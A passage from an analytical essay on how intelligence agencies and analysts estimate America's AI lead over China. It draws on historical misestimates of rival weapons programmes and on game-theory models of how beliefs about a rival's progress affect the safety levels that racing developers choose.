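Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI corrected its count of the world's chips in public, and anyone could see what had changed. Only people with a clearance can notice a similar mistake in a classified estimate, and few of them are specialists in AI. Secrecy also hides the government's views from companies that could help. Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, told The Cipher Brief that a published national strategy would help private companies understand how the government assesses China's capabilities. Agencies could publish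 their assumptions and arithmetic without revealing a source, much as the example above does.

Some of the estimators also belong to organisations that buy AI. The NSA and DIA are part of the Defense Department, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in January 2026 declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified networks and had a $200 million contract, but the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A department in that position has reasons to prefer estimates that show a small lead over a rival, since they justify buying faster and accepting fewer conditions from suppliers. This doesn't show that anyone at the NSA or DIA has distorted an estimate. Kozlowskyj found that the 2026 assessment's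 emphasis on technological leadership clashed with the administration's own cuts to research funding, which is mild evidence of independence.

Political pressure is more direct. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome answer. Either way, analysts who estimate China's AI progress will have noticed the dismissals. They also know what the president thinks about America's position in AI. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," Trump told AI executives on 29 September, as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to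 report on AI risks and government oversight*.

This kind of pressure may show mainly in what analysts leave out. Defense One links the missing passages on disinformation to the administration's dismantling of programmes to counter it. That is plausible, but analysts also have innocent reasons to cut material from a short report on threats worldwide.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy as leader of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence and had held the post for two months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie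 Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. Under its charter, the force must review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the White House could extend the work or transfer it to an agency. The article also lists Hegseth among the members and cites officials who said the force will leave most risk management to industry.

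There is a good case for giving Clayton both jobs. He can see the secret evidence about Chinese laboratories and order more collection when a policy decision depends on it. The force also works with American AI companies, so it could obtain the domestic half of the comparison, which intelligence analysts usually lack. If the two jobs were separate, policymakers might rely on a one-page summary or a percentage reported in the press.

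Clayton's policy job is a problem because it commits him to a conclusion in advance. He said Trump wanted a group to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", and has himself said that "the risk of not being first is high". If his analysts found that the lead is probably long enough to allow six months of mandatory testing, they would be giving their own director an argument against the light regulation that Trump prefers. Even without an order to change the finding, a cautious analyst might choose the lower end of the range, and nobody outside would know.

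As Clayton's defenders could point out, every director of national intelligence is a political appointee who advises the president, so the separation was never complete. But a director who only advises can report that the evidence is unclear and leave the decision to someone else. Clayton has to recommend something by the deadline, which makes uncertainty less welcome.

The benefits of access don't require one person to hold both jobs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a government-run AI project with a division that would both track adversaries' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, but it keeps the team that estimates catastrophic risks separate from the people who manage them. The paper also describes a Cold War precedent for getting intelligence to decision-makers quickly, a system for urgent messages called CRITIC. In its first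 year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour by improving communications, without requiring analysts to take charge of policy.

On balance, it would be safer for different people to hold the two jobs. If Clayton keeps both, the National Intelligence Council could issue its estimate of the lead, with any dissents, before the force makes its recommendations. Readers could then see whether the recommendations followed from the estimate.

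So far there is little to judge Clayton by. In mid-October, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported mostly positive reviews of him in Washington and said that his force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. This task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its duties include advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to a memorandum quoted in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. None of these announcements commits Clayton's force to publishing an estimate of the American lead.

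### British and Chinese practice

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees on the main assessments for ministers. Senior officials from policy departments, such as the Foreign Office and the Treasury, sit on it alongside the heads of the intelligence agencies. British practice therefore mixes intelligence and policy more openly than American practice traditionally has, though no single official on the committee both controls the evidence and writes the policy. The committee's assessments are normally secret.

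British analysts also have a standard scale of likelihood, with deliberate gaps between the ranges. A "remote chance" is up to 5% and "highly unlikely" is 10–20%, so the 7% in the worked example falls between the two. The analyst would have to choose one of the terms. Estimates like this are so rough that a difference of a percentage point or two doesn't mean much.

Chinese leaders presumably receive estimates of American AI from the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces, but outsiders seldom see more than public warnings such as Chen Yixin's remarks about Claude and GPT. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the ministry, publishes research on American technology policy. Foreign analysts read this research for clues, but they don't know how closely it matches what the ministry tells Chinese leaders.

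## How earlier estimates of rivals turned out

It may be years before anyone can check today's estimates of China's unreleased models. Older estimates of other rivals are easier to check, because governments have declassified many of them and historians now know roughly what the rivals had. Western officials and scientists overestimated the German atomic bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and biological weapons programmes. These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they are better evidence of how estimates fail than of how often they fail.

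### The German bomb

Allied physicists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. German scientists had made the first discoveries in the field and had started work on uranium two years before the Americans. HistoryNet notes that after an Allied raid on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans had quickly repaired it.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He was asking his own government to speed up, and he had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists knew what he knew and worked out how far they could have got with their earlier start.

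German officials, by contrast, had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum, and they continued research only on a modest scale.

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that a German atomic bomb was unlikely. It had a source inside a German scientific publisher, it could track the physicist Werner Heisenberg more easily than it would have expected if he were running a secret weapons project, and it saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, agreed but refused to treat the question as closed while any doubt remained. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, found the German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September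 1944* reproduces a passage in which the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves was still not fully satisfied until the Allies had seized the remaining scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) counts this intelligence effort as a success because it reached the right answer and convinced American leaders. By then, though, fear of a German bomb had helped turn a research programme into an enormous industrial one, and the work continued after its original reason had gone. The United States used its bombs on Japan, which American intelligence had never considered a serious atomic rival. Analysts had dismissed Japan partly because they thought it lacked the raw materials. They were right, but similar reasoning soon misled them about the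 Soviet Union.

### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, analysts at what would soon become the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), their later estimates became more precise but less accurate. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

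The analysts based much of their estimate on the Soviets' apparent shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and export restrictions kept the Soviets from getting related equipment. American ore could contain 50% uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to work with 1–2% ore. This was a handicap, but the Soviets found usable deposits in the Urals that Western geologists did not know about.

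Some evidence suggested there was no shortage of uranium ore. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for calcium of that purity on that scale was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted this figure but rejected it because they believed the Soviets could not have that much ore.

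In 1948 the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet ore reserves and their forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955, but they kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. If a shortage of ore was the main reason to expect a late bomb, they should have moved that date earlier when they raised the ore estimate.

American experience was a surprisingly good timetable, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it as one. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the absolute lower limit. The Soviets had started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts' earliest date was therefore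 about five months late, mostly because they had the wrong starting date, and the date they thought most likely was nearly four years late.

The close match was partly luck, because Soviet spies inside the American project helped make up for the poor ore. Burr (2009) estimates that they saved the Soviets a year or two. CIA analysts thought the Soviets had gained nothing from this espionage, and still thought so in July 1950, months after the British arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for it.

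The United States discovered the error after one of its weather planes picked up radioactive dust on a flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949. The dust set off the 112th alert of a new detection system, and the first that was not caused by a natural event. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, CIA analysts who had not heard about the dust issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

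The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date in its estimate, but the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date. An estimator who gives both dates can later cite whichever looks better, so it helps to ask in advance which date a policy depends on.

Houghton argues that, before the test, the late date made officials slow to rebuild the atomic intelligence organisation that had worked against Germany, and that this delay kept the estimates poor. After the test, officials moved quickly. The loss of the atomic monopoly was one reason for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Within weeks of the test, the Air Force estimated that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to targets in the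 north-western United States, but according to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Later estimates were lower but still far too high. The table shows the launcher forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960, the Air Force's separate figures, and the actual numbers, all from an account in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

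| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies could observe Soviet missile tests quite well, but they had almost no evidence about how many missiles the Soviets had built or where they had put them. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt he had to provide them because the Soviet ICBM was the greatest threat to the country and defence planners needed figures. Readers could not tell from the range of 140–200 launchers for mid-1961 how weak the evidence was.

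Soviet leaders added to American overestimates of their missile force. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts saw successful tests and assumed that large-scale deployment would follow. Earlier fears of a large Soviet bomber force had also proved exaggerated, but some analysts concluded from the small number of bombers that the Soviets were spending the money on missiles.

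Some of the evidence correctly suggested a smaller Soviet missile force. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel rightly concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but it still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Roland Inlow, who led a group of missile analysts at the CIA, calculated that a force of 500 would need as many as half a million construction workers, whose activity should have been hard to miss. By April 1960 a group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four others as possible and none as probable. The agencies reasoned that the lack of evidence did not rule out the missiles, because large parts of the country had not been photographed.

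The American military services tended to estimate the Soviet threat in ways that suited their budgets. In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. The CIA's figure was between the two. All three estimates were too high, so a compromise between the services would have been too high as well.

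Satellite photographs settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June the official estimate was still 50–100 launchers. An official memorandum of 6 September called that "probably too high", according to the State Department, and an estimate later that month cut it to 10–25.

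The September estimate, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reprints, deserves more credit than it usually gets. It forecast 75–125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250. The new photographs also supported the existing estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. So the same agencies could estimate Soviet forces well when they had good evidence.

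By then, senators including John F. Kennedy were using the missile gap against President Eisenhower. The forecast for 1961 was still largely unchanged when Kennedy was elected president in November 1960. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the US government had begun or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

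### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other medical products, did much of the work. Western agencies suspected that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, but they badly underestimated the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including plague and smallpox.

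In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

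The outbreak had revealed only one laboratory. Western governments learned of the rest from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of research centres and factories. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the equipment inside, and equipment for growing vaccine bacteria looks much like equipment for growing anthrax. The low estimates had made it easier for Western governments to accept a treaty with no inspections. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments pressed Soviet leaders in private about the programme, and the two sides visited some of each other's sites.

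Many Soviet officials had made the opposite mistake, believing that the United States had kept a secret programme too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined a tour of American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He moved to the United States the next year.

### From "already over" to DeepSeek's R1

Western predictions about Chinese AI have erred in both directions too. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. His dates closely followed the targets in a plan the Chinese government had published that summer. In June 2021 a Beijing institute announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Some Western commentators took this as a sign that China was ahead, although the model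 used only some of its parameters at a time and few outsiders could test it. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had in effect already won.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, and no Chinese company had anything as good. Opinion then shifted sharply toward a US lead. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, some experts estimated that it led China by three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026).

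DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised many national security officials and researchers, The Washington Times (2025) reported. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The shock came partly from investors misreading DeepSeek's figure for its training cost and partly from how good the model was.

R1 came earlier than the average lag would predict, but within Epoch AI's range. On published mathematics and programming tests, it did about as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had announced o1's scores in September 2024, a little over four months before R1's release, but had released only a weaker preview of the model at that time. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months would have put a Chinese equivalent in April 2025, and the shortest lag in its range, four months, would have put it in January. This comparison favors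 the trend because Epoch AI calculated those figures later, from data that includes R1's period. R1 may also have been weaker than o1 at tasks that these well-known tests don't measure.

Close observers had plenty of warning even without a formula. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024 and published V3, R1's base model, with a detailed technical report in December. Shortly after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost fit an existing trend. He was a competitor who supported chip controls and was writing after the event, but the dates are easy to check. A three-year lead in January 2025 would have meant that the best Chinese models were no better than American ones from before ChatGPT. People who still believed in a lead that long were surprised because they had not used the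 public evidence to update an old estimate.

### The swing of opinion about Kimi K3

Opinion swung again in 2026, this time in only four months. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute recalled in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that the usual view before July was that China was about seven months behind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". He was more cautious with Chow, saying he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

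| 2026 | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| before July | usual view, as Mahmood recalled it | about 7 months |
| 17 July | Axios | "gone" |
| July | Fedasiuk | "a matter of weeks" |
| July | scaling01, for K3 | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months, for open-weight models |
| November | Tom's Hardware | could grow to 9 months |

Measured estimates of the lag changed much less than the figures in headlines. The nine-month figure that Tom's Hardware gave in November was a projection from Mozilla's range, not a measurement.

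Part of the swing comes from when the estimates are made. Suppose a rival releases a model every six months, and each one is five months behind the leader on the day it comes out. Until the next release, the rival's best public model stays the same while the leader's models improve, so the lag grows from five months to eleven before dropping back to five. Estimates can therefore differ by as much as six months depending on their timing, even if the rival keeps a steady pace.

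K3's lag of 4.4 to 6.1 months in July would have grown to between 8.4 and 10.1 months by November if no Chinese company had released a better model. Moonshot did release one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the real lag was probably shorter. A nine-month estimate in November would not by itself have shown that China had slowed down, just as K3 did not show that it had sped up. A fair comparison uses the same point in two release cycles, or averages over a year or so.

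In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), analysts said that K3 showed the limits of American chip controls. By November, reporters were citing tighter chip controls as a reason for delays at Chinese laboratories. Both could be right, since the rule on rented chips took effect four months after K3's release, but a single model or delay is not enough evidence to judge the controls.

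### What the errors have in common

The four weapons cases do not show a constant bias, so a legislator can't correct estimates by moving them all a few months earlier or later. The direction of the error depended on what analysts assumed where they had no evidence. They overestimated the rival when they assumed the worst, as with German bombs and Soviet missiles, and underestimated it when they assumed that an obstacle, such as scarce uranium, would hold it back.

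Planning for a worst case can be sensible. Groves had good reason to keep working on a bomb while there was a small chance of a German one. Problems arise when readers mistake the worst case for the likely one. Inlow's calculation suggests that it is useful to ask what traces the worst case would leave and whether anyone has looked for them.

Analysts often assume that a rival will do what they would do in its place, a habit known as mirror-imaging. This worked rather well for estimating how long it would take to get from a reactor to a bomb, because physics is the same in both countries. It failed for estimating what the other side had chosen to do. Germany chose not to build a bomb, the Soviets chose to skip their first ICBM, and American and Soviet officials misread each other's intentions about biological weapons. American experience is therefore a rough guide to how long a Chinese training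 run takes, but a much weaker guide to whether Chinese leaders want to race towards the same kind of system.

Schmidt treated a plan as an achievement, and the CIA's analysts did the same with Khrushchev's plans for mass production. A government's target is decent evidence of what it wants and how it will spend money, but weak evidence of whether the work will succeed. One impressive release isn't good evidence of a trend either. In 1957 one missile test and a satellite led to a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, although the Soviets had shown only that they could build one.

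American trust in chip controls is the closest modern parallel to the earlier trust in uranium's scarcity. The parallel is imperfect, because ore deposits can lie undiscovered while advanced chips come from a few factories that analysts know about. The shortage of chips is real, as the shortage of rich ore was. But analysts who rely on it should say beforehand what evidence would change their minds, so that they don't explain away contrary evidence as happened with Bitterfeld.

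### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Released AI models are far easier to study than Soviet weapons were. American engineers couldn't test Soviet missiles, but evaluators can run Chinese open-weight models themselves. Chinese companies also publish technical papers, and they have reason to show what they can do because they want foreign customers. False claims are exposed sooner, too. Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet missiles for years, while UK AISI and CAISI published test results for K3 within a week of its release.

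AI changes much faster than missile forces, however. American intelligence took nearly four years to correct its first large overestimate of Soviet ICBMs, and launchers take so long to build that the corrected figures were still useful for planning. If correcting an estimate of an AI lead took four years, the models it described would no longer be in use. Even a correct estimate can be out of date within a few months.

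Copying is also a bigger problem than it was with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies stole atomic secrets once, which saved a year or two on one project. A company that distils a foreign model can repeat this with each new release, and outsiders struggle to tell how much it has gained. K3's replies often identify it as Anthropic's Claude, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That could be a sign of distillation, but a model can also learn the name from the many Claude replies on the public internet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor, and Kyle Chan both said that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

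The biggest difference is that a rival's unreleased AI models are harder to detect than missiles or atomic tests. The missile gap closed once satellites could cover every place where a large missile force might be, because officials could then be confident that no such force existed. A new AI model also leaves no trace like the dust from an atomic test, which a plane can collect thousands of kilometres away. A hidden model is more like the Soviet biological programme, because the work would take place in ordinary buildings with equipment that has legitimate uses. Western governments learned the size of that programme from a man who had worked in it, some 15 years after Biopreparat began.

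## How beliefs about a rival change the safety a leader chooses

A wrong estimate of a rival can make a race more dangerous even if neither side's technology changes. Officials who believe a rival is close may shorten their safety tests, much as fear of a missile gap sped up American weapons programmes. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are far too simple to predict what a government will do, but they show which assumptions would lead a sensible leader to cut safety. The models' results also differ on whether rivals should know more about each other.

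### A race between two informed teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

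A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

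- If it cuts safety and wins, it expects s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s.

The rival stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that es is at most Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief explanation.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

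If both teams believe the lead is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead is still 0.2, the leader has added 20 percentage points of risk unnecessarily, because it would have won without the cut.

Overestimating the lead harms the leader in a different way. A leader who believes the lead is 0.3 will choose a safety level of 0.6. A rival who knows the lead is really 0.2, and sees the leader's choice, can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning at that level is worth more to the rival than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader then loses the race, and the chance of disaster is 60%, the same as if both had known the true lead.

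A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would delay a laboratory by ten months, the lead is two months. If better testing methods cut that delay to five months, the same two-month lead becomes 0.4, and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8. Speeding up safety work therefore has the same effect in the model as lengthening the lead. Halving enmity would also double the leader's safety, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying to reduce it through joint projects and shared discoveries.

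When more than two teams compete, the pressure on the leader to cut safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, whatever that team's country. An American laboratory might be seven months ahead of every Chinese one but only two weeks ahead of another American one. The pressure would then come from the domestic rival, and a government could learn little about that pressure from even a perfect estimate of Chinese progress.

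The probabilities shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that each extra bit of safety requires the same sacrifice and prevents the same amount of risk, that the teams choose only once, and that they can't make an agreement.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

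If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level and each has half a chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(2e), again with a maximum of 1.

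If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If both capabilities are known to both teams, the leader's safety is Δ/e. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
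| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because no team knows whether it is weak enough to need to take risks or whether a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Laboratories now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, so they are no longer in that position.

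The last two columns are more relevant today. With two teams that know only their own strength, the winner takes big risks only if both are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². If they also know each other's strength, the winner takes big risks whenever the other team is close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. Two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful may take big risks once they learn they are almost equal.

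The first row is an exception, because teams with moderate enmity and a low µ are safer if they know everything than if each knows only its own strength. At an enmity of 0.5, the reverse is true once µ exceeds about 1.7. The paper's abstract says that more knowledge means more danger, without mentioning this exception, so on its own it overstates the case for secrecy.

### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

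In that model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score's chance of winning approaches 100% and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the older model is a limiting case of the newer one.

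Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how much luck affects the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6, where luck matters less. Below that, it is safer. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut safety if a tiny advantage decides the race, but much less reason if luck largely decides the winner. With public knowledge, a weak state can also see that it is too far behind to win by gambling, while a weak state that can see only its own position may gamble anyway.

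Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they spent more and kept more secret. The example fits their claim, but the Second World War had also made the countries far worse enemies, which would have had a similar effect.

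Some of their other cases are weaker. They use South Africa's secret nuclear programme to illustrate a small gap with a capable leader and little knowledge of it. South Africa built six bombs while the superpowers had tens of thousands, so the gap hardly seems small. They give one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, which is enough to explain the theory but not to test it.

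Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This seems closer to AI, since laboratories in both countries would be running powerful models before anyone had won. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If both contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless they would have had more safety than they needed.

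A longer lead can also increase the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary says that a longer lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that has fallen far behind a bitter enemy may be willing to use a technology before it is safe.

### Pausing out of self-interest

Opponents of a pause often argue that each country does better to keep racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this argument for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for both states.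 The results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because a catastrophe here can be many times worse than a rival's victory, while in Armstrong's model it is never worse.

W is the winner's advantage and plays much the same role as enmity. The uncertainty σ is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness m, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, s the 85% chance that racing goes safely, and B = (1 − s)/σ.

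- If the other state pauses, it is best to pause when C is at least W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.
- If the other state races, it is best to pause when C is at least sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the following stable outcomes, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States are level | One state leads by 0.2 |
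|---|---|---|
| 1 | both race | both race |
| 3 | both pause, or both race | leader pauses, rival races |
| 5 | both pause, or both race | both pause |
| 10 | both pause | both pause |

Pausing can therefore be a better choice than racing. When the states are level and a catastrophe is three or five times as bad as a safe win is good, each wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust.

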